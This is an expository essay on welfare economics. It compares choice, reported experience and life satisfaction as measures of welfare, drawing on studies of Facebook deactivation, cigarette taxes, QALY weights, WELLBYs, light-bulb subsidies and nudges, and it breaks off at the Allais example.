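Levitt did not measure how much people valued the options before they chose. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) measured both this value and later well-being for Facebook. They asked 2,844 American users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and the median answer was about 100 dollars. They then randomly chose some of the users to deactivate in the weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, and verified that those users did so.

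By the usual economic measure, those users gave up something worth about 100 dollars a month. Yet their reported well-being rose slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. They spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarized political views. After the experiment ended, they used Facebook much less than the people who had not deactivated.

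They also valued Facebook less after the four weeks. *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*, in Chicago Policy Review, reports that the payment users would accept to deactivate fell by 14 percent. Allcott and colleagues conclude that traditional measures may overstate how much Facebook benefits its users.

The fall suggests that some users had misjudged life without Facebook and learned from trying it. But four weeks away may also have weakened a habit, in which case their tastes changed and their first answers were not mistaken. Although users felt a little better on average after leaving Facebook, they still wanted a substantial sum, 86 dollars, to do so again. In an earlier version of the paper, Allcott and colleagues noted that even the lower valuations implied large benefits to users. Perhaps people value news and contact with distant friends for reasons that a well-being survey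 doesn't capture, or perhaps they hadn't noticed that their mood had improved. The trial cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

It also covers a limited situation. Stanford Magazine's *All Right Now* reports that the recruits spent at least 15 minutes a day on Facebook and were willing to deactivate it. They knew they had left, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. Their friends stayed on Facebook, so we can't infer from the result how people would feel if everyone left together.

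### Wanting without liking

Some people check Facebook without expecting to enjoy it and without any other purpose. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge explains behaviour like this by distinguishing liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, a motivation to pursue it that can arise whether or not the person expects pleasure. Wanting in this sense differs from a considered desire. A smoker who desires to quit may still feel a strong pull towards a cigarette when she smells smoke.

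Much of the evidence comes from rats. A rat can't report pleasure, but its face reacts to tastes much as a human baby's does. It licks its lips at sugar and gapes at something bitter. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. (Dopamine carries signals between brain cells and is often called the pleasure chemical.) The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips when sugar touched their tongues. In other experiments, electrically stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat far more, but they didn't react to food with more pleasure.

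Berridge's group used laser light to activate part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation, whenever a rat came near a rod that gave electric shocks. Some of the rats became attracted to the rod and touched it repeatedly. The man with amnesia returned to his faulty toaster because he had forgotten the shock, but these rats kept returning to the rod within the same session.

There is less evidence from humans, but it supports the same conclusion. In a small 1991 experiment, former heroin users worked for injections of a low dose of morphine but not for a placebo, although they reported no difference in how the two made them feel. Some patients with Parkinson's disease begin to gamble or shop compulsively when they take drugs that imitate dopamine, and stop when the dose comes down. Litt, Khan and Shiv found in 2010 that ordinary consumers who had failed to win a prize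 would pay more for it than those who had won it, but were also more likely to trade it away once they got it.

Berridge and Terry Robinson used the distinction to explain addiction. They proposed that repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system more sensitive to cues associated with the drug, such as a syringe or a particular street. The cues then trigger stronger wanting, even if the pleasure from the drug stays the same or declines. An addict can therefore correctly predict that the next dose will disappoint him and still take it.

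A simple model shows how a cue could reverse a choice without changing anyone's beliefs. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes a person who acts on a mixture of long-run and short-run utility:

u = λ·u_L + (1 − λ)·u_S.

Here u_L is the long-run utility of an action, u_S is its short-run utility, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the long run. Suppose smoking a cigarette has a long-run utility of −4 and a short-run utility of 6, and not smoking has a utility of 0. If λ is normally 0.7, the cigarette is worth 0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × 6 = −1, and the smoker refuses it. If the smell of smoke lowers λ to 0.5, the cigarette is worth +1, and she lights it.

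It is uncertain how much of ordinary life works like this. The clearest cases involve drugs, illness or direct interference with the brain, and a rat's facial reaction is only indirect evidence of what it feels. Wanting could explain why Facebook users demanded so much money to give up something that did not make them happier, but Allcott and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### Could brain measurements settle the question?

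If wanting and liking depend on different processes, a brain scan might show which of them produced a choice. Zhu argues that neural evidence can help in this way only under certain conditions. The signal has to track the same quantity across many tasks, and researchers have to rule out other models that would explain it equally well. Anyone drawing conclusions about welfare also has to state what they count as welfare, and any policy based on the evidence has to be practical and fair.

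Dopamine shows why the first two conditions are demanding. In a widely used model of learning, it signals a prediction error,

δ = r + γ·V(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward just received, V is how much future reward the animal expects from its situation, and γ is the weight it gives to the future. Suppose a monkey gets juice worth 5 and expects nothing afterwards. If the juice is a surprise, V(now) is 0 and δ is 5. Once the monkey has learned to expect the juice, V(now) is 5 and δ is 0. The dopamine response to the juice disappears, and a response to the signal that announces it appears instead. A researcher who took dopamine as a measure of pleasure would wrongly conclude that the juice no longer tasted good. And since Berridge's theory also predicts a response to the signal, that response alone cannot show whether the monkey is wanting the juice or updating a prediction.

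Better measurements could solve this problem. Two theories may predict the same purchases by a smoker but different brain activity, and a scan could then provide evidence for one over the other. More importantly, Zhu also argues that no measurement can settle which standard of welfare to use. Even if a scan proved that a smell had triggered the smoker's purchase, we would still need a reason to disregard choices triggered by cues before we could call the purchase a mistake. A father who gets out of bed when his baby cries is also responding to a cue, and few people would say we should disregard his choice.

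Brain scans are also often unnecessary. If surveys and purchases show how far smokers depart from their own long-run aims, brain data will not change the best tax on cigarettes. Supporters of the United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, a major intervention that Zhu examines, did not rely on brain measurements.

### What a gap shows by itself

If people feel worse after choosing one option than they would have felt after choosing another, they did not maximize their enjoyment. This refutes the assumption that an economist can always infer experience from choice, but it doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. The doctor at the famous hospital might have misjudged the job, valued the training, deferred to her husband or been unable to resist the hospital's prestige, and more than one of these could be true. To find out, someone would have to ask what she expected before she went and whether,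 knowing how it felt, she would go again. Her answer to the second question could still be misleading, because she might have talked herself into being glad.

Even when people choose what they expect to make them happiest, they may not be choosing it for that reason. Medical students usually ranked a programme higher if they expected to be happier there, yet they gave prestige and their partners' wishes far more weight in choosing than in predicting their happiness. Their rankings and predictions may have agreed so often because a programme that is better in one respect tends to be better in others. Relying on that agreement would lead to mistakes when people have to give up one good thing to get another, which is when advice about welfare matters most.

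## Should reported experience replace choice as the measure of welfare?

Since choices are an imperfect guide to how people's lives feel, a government could measure the feelings instead. Kahneman made the case for this in two papers. In *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, Kahneman and Sugden (2005) considered using experienced utility to weigh the costs and benefits of public projects. In *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, Dolan and Kahneman (2008) applied the idea to medicine. Both papers concern things that nobody buys, such as clean air or a cure for blindness. Economists have no purchases to observe, so they often ask people what they would pay, or how many years of life they would give up, and treat the answers as decision utility.

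### The argument for experience

The argument needs four premises:

1. A policy is good for people to the extent that it improves how their lives feel.
2. When people state what they would pay or give up for something, they rely on a forecast of how it would feel.
3. Those forecasts are systematically wrong.
4. Researchers can measure how people's lives feel without asking for a forecast.

Kahneman and Sugden attribute the mistaken forecasts to unforeseen adaptation and to the focusing illusion, which a valuation survey encourages because it has to name the thing it asks about. Kahneman's *QALYs versus Experience* (2008) describes a study in which the psychologist Norbert Schwarz asked Americans how much pleasure they got from their cars. The car's value correlated at 0.35 with their answers but not at all with how much they had enjoyed driving to work that morning. People enjoy an expensive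 car when they think about it, which they usually don't do on the way to work.

Mistaken forecasts can also make valuations inconsistent. As in the mug experiment, an economist valuing a park could get very different answers depending on whether residents imagine gaining it or losing it. Kahneman and Sugden suggest that measures of experience might avoid such anomalies. If residents use the Day Reconstruction Method to report how they felt yesterday, they don't have to imagine gaining or losing anything. However, researchers then have to estimate statistically how much of the residents' mood is due to the park, and this estimate may also be wrong, because people who live near parks differ from other people in many ways.

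Even a perfect estimate would not establish the first premise. Medical students gave weight to prestige even though they did not expect it to make them happier, so even with perfect forecasts their choices would differ from the ones that would make them happiest. Dolan and Kahneman argue that decision utility is unlikely to produce meaningful data about the utility of different experiences, and the evidence on forecasting supports them. But this is a reason to replace choice with experience only for someone who already thinks policies should aim at better experiences.

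A government that measured welfare by reported experience would probably change its priorities. Kahneman reports that American women spent about 18 percent of their time in an unpleasant state, as measured by the U-index, and that the tenth of people who suffered most accounted for close to 40 percent of all the unpleasant time. He concluded that a government trying to reduce suffering should start with mental illness and chronic pain. Abolishing commuting would lower the 18 percent figure by only about 1.5 percentage points, though he considered even that a major achievement.

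### Do cigarette taxes make smokers happier?

Economists agree that people smoke less when cigarettes cost more, but they disagree about whether a tax is good for smokers. In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of rational addiction, smokers have already weighed the pleasure against the harm. A tax can only make them worse off, because if smoking less were better for them, they would already smoke less. In a rival theory by Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi, smokers would like to quit but lack self-control, and a tax helps them.

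The rival theory multiplies the value of everything after the present by an extra factor β, which is less than 1. Suppose that a cigarette gives a smoker pleasure worth 6 at once and does harm worth 10 later, and that β = 0.5. (The figures are invented, and there is no other discounting.) Smoking today is worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1 to her, so she smokes. From today's point of view, smoking tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2, so she hopes to stop tomorrow. But tomorrow she faces the same calculation and smokes again. A tax that costs her 2 units per cigarette lowers the value of smoking now to −1, so she stops. As she sees it today, she loses 1 now but gains 2 for each later day on which she would have smoked. A smoker who did not foresee her own weakness would see only the loss, because she would expect to stop tomorrow without the tax.

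Both theories predict that smokers buy fewer cigarettes when the tax rises, so purchases alone cannot show which is right. In *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (2002, published in a journal in 2005), Gruber and Mullainathan instead used answers to survey questions about happiness, collected from Americans between 1973 and 1998 and from Canadians between 1985 and 1998.

A state might raise its tax during a boom, when everyone is happier. Gruber and Mullainathan therefore tested whether a higher tax changed the happiness of likely smokers relative to that of people in the same state who were unlikely to smoke. They estimated each person's probability of smoking, P, from age, sex, income, education, religious attendance and other characteristics. They did not use actual smoking because the tax affects who smokes, and the people it has helped may include some who quit. In simplified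 form, they estimated the equation

chance of being unhappy = a + b·T + c·P + g·(T × P) + other factors,

where T is the tax and the other factors include the state and the year. The number g is the effect of the tax on someone certain to smoke, compared with its effect on someone certain not to.

On this comparison, each extra cent of tax lowered the chance of answering "not too happy" by 0.156 percentage points in the United States and the chance of being unhappy by 0.048 points in Canada. The American figure implies that a 50-cent tax improves a smoker's happiness as much as moving from the poorest quarter of the population to the richest, which is hard to believe. Gruber and Mullainathan were also surprised by the size of the effects, and they warn that their figures may understate the effect of income on happiness. The implied effects are smaller when two people's chances of smoking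 are closer together. If one person has a 60 percent chance of smoking and another has a 20 percent chance, a 10-cent rise changes the difference in their chances of answering "not too happy" by 0.4 × 1.56, or about 0.6 percentage points.

The result held up when Gruber and Mullainathan allowed the happiness of likely smokers to follow its own trend over time. Taxes on beer and petrol had no clear similar effect, so likely smokers were probably not just benefiting from what governments did with the money. According to the World Database of Happiness, American figures from a later version of the study show less unhappiness among likely smokers and little change among others, so the result does not come from non-smokers becoming unhappier. But the surveys did not follow individual smokers before and after a tax rise. Smokers had less education on average, and anything else that made less educated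 people happier in the same places and years could have produced the same pattern.

Bernheim (2008) makes a more basic objection in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, arguing that the finding "proves nothing about smokers' well-being" because people may report how happy they are compared with what they expect. In a made-up example, half of a group of smokers have a true well-being of 0 and the other half have 10. A tax lowers the happier half to 8, so the group's average falls from 5 to 4. Suppose a smoker with well-being u reports Q(u) − 0.5·Q(average), where Q rises slowly at both ends of the scale and steeply in the middle: Q(0) = 0, Q(4) = 2, Q(5) = 5, Q(8) = 9.5 and Q(10) = 10. The unhappier half's reports rise from −2.5 to −1, and the happier half's rise from 7.5 to 8.5. Everyone reports being happier, although nobody is better off and half are worse off.

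Gruber and Mullainathan argued that reporting errors could explain their result only if the errors changed in the same places as the taxes, and only among likely smokers. If a tax made smokers expect less from life, their reporting could change in this way, so the argument does not answer Bernheim. But his case depends on a rather special reporting rule, and people seem to read happiness scales more evenly than Q does. The study is modest evidence that the taxes help some smokers, but a poor guide to how much they help.

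### Patients or the public?

Health economists often measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in worse health counts as less. To find out how much less, researchers can ask people how much of their life they would give up to be healthy. Someone who thinks ten years with a condition are as good as six healthy years gives each year with the condition a weight of 0.6.

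Kahneman noted in 2007 that in Britain and most other places, researchers ask the public how bad a health condition is, although patients usually rate their condition as less bad than healthy people do. He thought asking a sighted person about blindness mainly measures how much that person fears it. The public also gives less weight to energy and vitality, which strongly affect how people rate their own lives.

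Whether the public or patients set the weights can determine which treatments get funded. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the public gives a weight of 0.6 to life with a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag), while patients give it 0.85. People adapt much less to depression, so suppose the public gives it 0.75 and patients give it 0.7. The three treatments below cost the same, and their benefits last ten years.

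| Treatment | QALYs gained, by the public's weights | QALYs gained, by patients' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a colostomy | 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 | 10 × (1 − 0.85) = 1.5 |
| Curing depression | 10 × (1 − 0.75) = 2.5 | 10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3 |
| Saving the life of someone with a permanent colostomy | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.85 = 8.5 |

A health service that could afford two of these treatments would save the life under either set of weights. It would then reverse the colostomy if it used the public's weights, or cure the depression if it used patients' weights. Using colostomy patients' weights lowers the value of reversing a colostomy but raises the value of keeping people who have one alive, so it does not simply move money away from them.

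Current and former patients both know what a condition is like, but they disagree about how bad it is. Kahneman describes a 2006 study that compared people with a colostomy, people whose colostomy had been reversed and people who had never had one. The three groups' moods hardly differed. Yet the former patients remembered that time as terrible, and they said they would give up twice as much of their remaining lives to avoid a colostomy as current patients would. Kahneman takes this as evidence that people value a condition as a change from their present state. The former patients were looking back from good health and relying on memory, so having had the experience did not make them reliable judges of it.

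The current patients were also willing to give up part of their remaining lives to be rid of the colostomy, although their mood was about as good as anyone else's. The question may have reminded them of something they usually forget, or they may have cared about things that a mood rating misses, such as privacy. Either way, these trade-offs measure patients' decision utility rather than their experience. A health service that went by experience would have to use the mood ratings, and would then see little benefit in reversing a colostomy.

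The best argument for listening to the public is that the public pays for the health service and anyone may need it. That gives people a claim to decide how the service spends their money, but they may still be wrong about what a colostomy is like. It would be sensible to tell them how patients feel before asking what they want.

### A price for life satisfaction

The British government already assigns a monetary value to reported well-being. Since 2011 its statisticians have asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile they find the things they do, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) explains how officials can use such evidence alongside older methods when they appraise a project. One reason it gives is that people may mispredict what will make them happy.

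Officials call one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year a WELLBY, and value it at £13,000. HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* gives a range of £10,000 to £16,000. If a project to reduce loneliness raised the satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.3 points for two years, it would produce 1,000 × 0.3 × 2 = 600 WELLBYs, worth £7.8 million, with a range of £6 million to £9.6 million.

A WELLBY is worth the same whether the person who gains it is rich or poor, which is an advantage over measuring willingness to pay. It is also worth the same whether someone rises from 2 to 3 or from 7 to 8, which assumes that the scale is evenly spaced. The monetary value of a WELLBY still depends partly on preferences. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* bases the lower figure on the government's existing value for a QALY and the upper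 one on estimates of what people would pay for more life satisfaction.

The 2021 guidance still appears to be current. In February 2026 the UK government published *The Green Book (2026)*, a new edition of its main appraisal manual, which counts all the benefits, costs and risks that affect people's wellbeing. In June a member of Parliament asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the separate guidance on wellbeing. In her reply, recorded in Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), she referred to the 2021 version and did not announce a new one.

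### What feelings leave out

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 2010 that people value things besides how they feel, so a measure of feelings is not a measure of their welfare. Robert Nozick had earlier imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. He thought they would have good reason not to spend their lives in it, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. Bernheim describes a milder case, a pill that provides all the sensations of a two-week holiday and the belief that it really happened. He suspects that most people would prefer the real holiday, and he sees no valid reason to overrule them.

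Defenders of experience can reply that few public policies offer people illusions. When a council makes a road quieter or a hospital makes a procedure less painful, how people feel is most of what matters. Kahneman and his co-authors required a separate value judgment for this kind of case in 1997, and measuring experience seems right for it. But the reply doesn't extend to schools or a free press, which people want for many reasons besides how they feel.

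The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised a different problem, which is that people can adapt to deprivation and become content with very little. A woman whose parents kept her out of school may be cheerful and expect nothing more. A government that counted only her feelings would have little reason to educate girls like her. Her ratings might match those of a dialysis patient who has learned to enjoy life again, and both really are cheerful. But her parents denied her schooling that they could have given her, and she never had the chance to find out whether she wanted it.

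Momentary ratings might reveal exhaustion or fear that she no longer mentions when asked about her life as a whole. This would help only if her moods had adapted less than her overall judgment, but Kahneman believes that moods usually adapt sooner. A better reply to Sen is that choices have the same weakness. A woman who has never hoped to read, for example, may turn down a free literacy class. Sen's objection therefore does not favor choice over experience, but it does give governments a reason to provide some things, such as schooling, even if people neither ask for them nor report missing them.

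### Can one answer sum up a life?

Bernheim also objects that a survey answer may not combine the parts of a person's life as that person would. A woman may be hungry, proud of her daughter and worried about money at once, and her brain may not combine these into one level of well-being. When a researcher asks how happy she is, she may put together an answer on the spot and give too much weight to whatever comes to mind. She may leave out the satisfaction of behaving honourably because she doesn't think of it as happiness. Researchers can ask a broader question, but Bernheim sees no way to test whether the answer omits anything important. The woman's view of her twenties may also change with age, and someone would have to decide whether to use her judgment at 25 or at 50.

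Economists cannot avoid the problem by defining welfare as whatever people report. As Bernheim points out, a man with a gun to his head will report being extremely happy if the gunman demands it. If people are asked only about momentary feelings, they don't have to summarize them, but the analyst then has to decide how to weigh enjoyment against worry, and one moment against another.

The medical students' rankings of hospitals agreed more often with where they expected to stand between the worst and best possible lives than with how happy they expected to be on a typical day. This suggests that when people answer a broad question, they weigh things more as they do when they choose, though some gap between answers and choices remains. Bernheim thinks that choices are no better than survey answers at revealing an inner state of well-being. He prefers to define welfare directly by choice, which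 is difficult when a person's choices conflict.

### Satisfaction as a third standard

Kahneman once measured well-being by adding up momentary feelings, but he said in the 2007 lecture that he had found this position untenable. He had moved to what he called a hybrid model, in which both how people feel and what they think about their lives matter. In later interviews, he said that people seek satisfaction with their lives more than moment-to-moment happiness.

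In the lecture, Kahneman equates life satisfaction with remembered utility at one point and with decision utility at another, but it differs from both. Remembered utility is a judgment of a past episode, whereas someone judging her life as a whole can also consider her career, her children and how she compares with her neighbours. Life satisfaction differs from decision utility because people, including some of the medical students, sometimes choose what they expect to leave them less satisfied. It also differs from experienced utility, since Kahneman puts the correlation between the two at about 0.4, or perhaps 0.6 after correcting for measurement error.

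Marriage shows how the three standards can diverge. People usually choose to marry, so marriage has high decision utility. German women's satisfaction with life rose around their wedding and then largely fell back. To understand daily experience, Kahneman compared how American women with and without partners spent their time. Those with partners spent less time alone (15 percent versus 28), but also less time with friends and relatives outside the immediate family (3 percent versus 16) and more on household tasks (31 percent versus 23). He thought these gains and losses were enough to explain why married women were not much happier than before. A woman who calls her marriage the best thing in her life could accept all of this, because she is not claiming that it made her daily life more enjoyable.

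The British government's use of life satisfaction therefore differs somewhat from what Kahneman and Sugden had proposed. A WELLBY measures what people think of their lives when asked, though they may spend most of the day thinking about something else. This doesn't make it a worse standard, but it must be defended differently, on the grounds that people's judgments of their own lives deserve weight even when those judgments don't match their moods. Kahneman thought both kinds of measure deserved weight and saw no obvious way to balance them. He favoured collecting several measures and leaving the trade-offs to policymakers, because he did not believe survey respondents could make them.

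## Can people's mistakes be separated from their real preferences?

Someone who wants to keep choice as the measure of welfare can try to correct for mistaken choices. The amnesiac would pay to replace his faulty toaster if he knew about the shocks, so an economist could attribute that preference to him. Hausman calls this approach preference purification, which means reconstructing the preferences a person would have acted on without errors of reasoning, information or self-control.

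### How to purify a preference

An analyst starts with a model of how someone chooses, including the influences that might mislead them. She labels some of those influences as errors and works out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe several versions of this procedure, which differ mainly in which influences count as errors.

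The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin use people's choices to infer what they would prefer without their false beliefs. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads five times in a row, and a man would rather have a bet that pays $90 on tails than one that pays $100 on heads. If he prefers more money to less, he must think that tails is more likely. He is wrong, so the analyst infers that he would take the $100 bet if he knew the odds.

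Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker designed a method for professionals who decide on behalf of others, such as a doctor with an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about treatments. They assume the doctor should choose the treatment with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. But people often choose as if the probabilities differed from the stated ones. Bleichrodt and his colleagues estimate this distortion and remove it.

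Suppose, using invented figures, that the patient had said living with her illness was exactly as good as an operation with a 90 percent chance of curing her and a 10 percent chance of killing her. Let full health be worth 1 and death 0. Taken at face value, her answer implies that life with the illness is worth 0.9. But if she gives a 90 percent chance a weight of only 0.7, life with the illness is worth 0.7. The doctor can offer an operation with an 80 percent chance of success, which has an expected utility of 0.8, so he would operate only if he corrected her answer. If she were awake and gave an 80 percent chance a weight of 0.6, she would refuse the operation, because 0.6 is less than 0.7.

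The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought the idea to a wide audience in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge steers people by changing how they see their options, without removing any. Thaler and Sunstein want to steer people towards what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In their best-known example, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The director has to put something at the front, so Thaler and Sunstein argue that she should choose the arrangement that is best for the customers.

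### Putting a price on a mistake

Economists call a cost that people impose on themselves by mistake an internality, by analogy with an externality, a cost they impose on others. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, estimated the internality in buying light bulbs. Compact fluorescent bulbs used about a quarter of the electricity of traditional incandescent bulbs and lasted about eight times as long. Each compact fluorescent saved about $5 a year, but in 2010 Americans had them in only 28 percent of the sockets that could take them. Some people disliked them, while others may not have known or thought about the savings. Many governments, including the US government, had passed laws against traditional incandescents, partly on the grounds that buyers were overlooking the savings.

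Allcott and Taubinsky gave a national sample of Americans $10 each to spend on light bulbs. People chose between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescents at 15 different pairs of prices, which showed how much more, or less, they would pay for the fluorescent bulb. Some then learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents but $16 with a fluorescent bulb, while a control group read about bulb sales and the number of bulbs in use. Everyone then made the 15 choices again, knowing that one of their 30 choices would be carried out. The cost information raised what people would pay for the fluorescent bulb, relative to the incandescents, by $2.30 on average.

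Let v be how much more the fluorescent bulb is really worth to a buyer than the incandescents, and let b be the amount by which she undervalues it. Before she learns the costs, she will pay up to v − b extra for it. If learning them removes her mistake and has no other effect, she will then pay up to v extra, so the change in what she will pay equals b, the size of her mistake.

A subsidy affects only people who are close to switching, so its size should depend on their mistakes rather than on everyone's. The best subsidy, s\*, satisfies

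s\* = B(c − s\*),

where c is the extra cost of producing the fluorescent bulb and B(p) is the average mistake of people who are just willing to pay p extra for it. Here c was about zero, because both packs sold for about $4. The table shows the effect of raising the subsidy in steps.

| Subsidy | Share of purchases that switch | Extra they would have paid before the information | Average mistake | Gain or loss per package sold |
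|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $1 | 12.6% | −$0.50 | $2.11 | +$0.20 |
| $1 to $2 | 5.2% | −$1.50 | $2.16 | +$0.03 |
| $2 to $3 | 2.8% | −$2.50 | $3.41 | +$0.03 |
| $3 to $4 | 3.0% | −$3.50 | $1.77 | −$0.05 |
| $4 to $10 | 1.7% | −$5 to −$9 | $1.77 | −$0.08 |
| Ban on incandescents | 4.3% | −$15 | $1.77 | −$0.57 |

People who switched to the fluorescent bulb for the first dollar of subsidy thought it was worth 50 cents less to them than the incandescents, but they undervalued it by $2.11. Each of them therefore gained $1.61 by switching, or 20 cents averaged over all packages sold. The total gain is greatest with a $3 subsidy, at about 26 cents per package. A ban on incandescents, which has the same effect as an unlimited subsidy, produces an overall loss of 44 cents per package.

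Most of that loss falls on the 4.3 percent who refused the fluorescent bulb even when it was $10 cheaper. The experiment could not measure how strongly they preferred incandescents, so Allcott and Taubinsky assumed $15, based on what such people said. But even at $10, the lowest figure consistent with their choices, the ban would cause a loss of about 22 cents per package if their average mistake were still $1.77. These calculations leave out pollution, which might justify a ban.

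### Are informed choices free of mistakes?

Allcott and Taubinsky consider their assumption about informed choices perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. People might have chosen the fluorescent bulb to please the experimenters, but the effect was about as large among people who also learned that these bulbs contain mercury and warm up slowly. Some people may not have absorbed the information, since only about 30 percent of those who received it later gave a correct figure for the savings. Their mistakes would then be larger than estimated.

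The information may also have left other mistakes uncorrected. Unusually many people valued the two packs almost equally, which would be a strange coincidence if they were all fully accounting for savings of about $40. Perhaps they gave too little weight to savings that arrive a few cents at a time. In a rough calculation that counted this as a mistake too, Allcott and Taubinsky found that the best subsidy rose to $8 and that a ban produced a gain of $1.22 per package instead of a loss.

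They also ran an experiment with 1,087 shoppers in four large stores. Similar information had no detectable effect on which bulbs people bought, but an extra 20 percent discount raised the share who bought fluorescent bulbs by about 10 percentage points. The shoppers may have already known the costs, because such stores often display them.

But sales can stay the same even if shoppers had been making mistakes. Suppose information raises the extra amount one shopper would pay for the fluorescent bulb from −$1 to +$1, and lowers it for another from +$1 to −$1. They swap purchases, so total sales don't change, though both had been choosing badly. To find the right subsidy, an economist has to know how each person's valuation changed, which the store experiment could not measure.

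### Better off as judged by whom?

The light-bulb study relies on the judgment of buyers who have just learned the costs. Thaler and Sunstein promise more broadly that nudges will make people better off "as judged by themselves". That phrase is meant to answer the charge that an official is imposing her own values. But people judge the same thing differently at different times, and the phrase doesn't specify which judgment counts.

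Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describes a driver at a dealer's desk who turns down a $75 safety package that includes a rear-view camera because she judges that she is better off without it. She might have judged otherwise if she had seen the accident figures, and after a year of parking with a camera she might not want a car without one. An official who promised to follow her own judgment could therefore defend either selling her the camera or leaving her alone.

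Sunstein (2017) accepts that the phrase in the title of *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'* is ambiguous. Its meaning is clearest when people already know what they want and a nudge helps them get it, as a signpost helps someone looking for the exit. The phrase can also apply to people who want help resisting a temptation. But Sunstein recognizes that people may be content with the results of either of two opposite nudges, or may form their preferences only after a nudge.

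In one case that Sunstein and the economist Robert Sugden debated, a patient named Thomas will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way his doctor steers him. Sunstein would go by the preferences Thomas has afterwards. By that standard, Thomas is better off as judged by himself whether the doctor steers him towards the operation or away from it. Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, replies that it is a mistake to think of nudges as changing preferences here. He had taken "as judged by themselves" to refer to preferences hidden in Thomas all along, but he doubts that psychology supports the idea of such preferences.

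Sugden's earlier paper, *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles*, argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of the phrase. The first covers a wide range of nudges but no longer rules out paternalism. Under the second, the claim that people want what officials nudge them towards has real content, but it applies to far fewer cases. Thomas's case supports this criticism, because the test approves two opposite nudges and so puts no limit on what the doctor may do.

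Approval after the event is also easy to obtain. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, discuss a proposal to give cafeteria customers smaller plates, on the theory that large plates create an illusion that makes people take too much. Customers reported being just as satisfied with the smaller plates. But people may also treat the size of a plate as a guide to how much food it is proper to take, in which case the smaller plate introduces a bias instead of removing one. We can't tell from the customers' satisfaction which happened. People readily come to accept what they get, as the Texas voters did when they came to think better of George Bush within a month of his victory.

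### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues argue that the cafeteria director may not find an answer even with the best-informed judgment. She needs to know what her customers would prefer if they made no errors, and that preference must not depend on where she puts the food. Thaler and Sunstein assume that such preferences exist but do not defend the assumption.

To test whether mistakes can be separated from real preferences, Infante and colleagues imagine a customer, Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the display. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but these facts may not determine how much health he should give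 up for the pleasure. If they don't, he may feel drawn to whatever is at the front, just as Joe does, and taking it is not an error of reasoning. In that case, Joe's choice would still depend on the display even after all his errors were removed.

If a perfectly rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking of cake and fruit, and it is hard to see why that ranking should count as Joe's. The philosopher Johanna Thoma similarly argues that even if people with vague attitudes ought to adopt precise preferences, it doesn't follow that a precise measure of their welfare already exists for an economist to find.

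Infante and colleagues conclude that purification treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, but the shell misinforms it or prevents it from carrying out its decisions. They argue that the method makes sense only if people are like this, though nobody claims that such an agent literally exists. Psychologists can explain Joe's choice without assuming an inner agent. The display directs his attention, which affects how much weight he gives to taste and health. Calling one pattern of attention correct adds nothing to this explanation.

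Some economists might identify the inner agent with slow, deliberate thinking, which psychologists often contrast with fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that nothing in the psychologists' theory implies that slow thinking produces consistent preferences. Slow thinking probably evolved later, to support the automatic processes, and may not be able to settle every choice by itself.

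The unconscious patient shows why the objection matters in practice. The man betting on the coin was wrong about the odds. The patient knew that her chance was 90 percent but gave it less weight than expected utility theory recommends. Infante and colleagues accept that a doctor may have to reconcile a patient's inconsistent answers to reach a decision. They object only to presenting the result as what she really wanted. Bleichrodt and colleagues call the existence of true underlying preferences controversial, and defend their assumptions as the best available when a decision is unavoidable.

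People do sometimes correct their own preferences, and this is probably the best evidence for purification. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two imaginary choices that the economist Maurice Allais had devised:

- $500,000 for certain, or a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million with an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
- An 11 percent chance of $500,000, or a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million.

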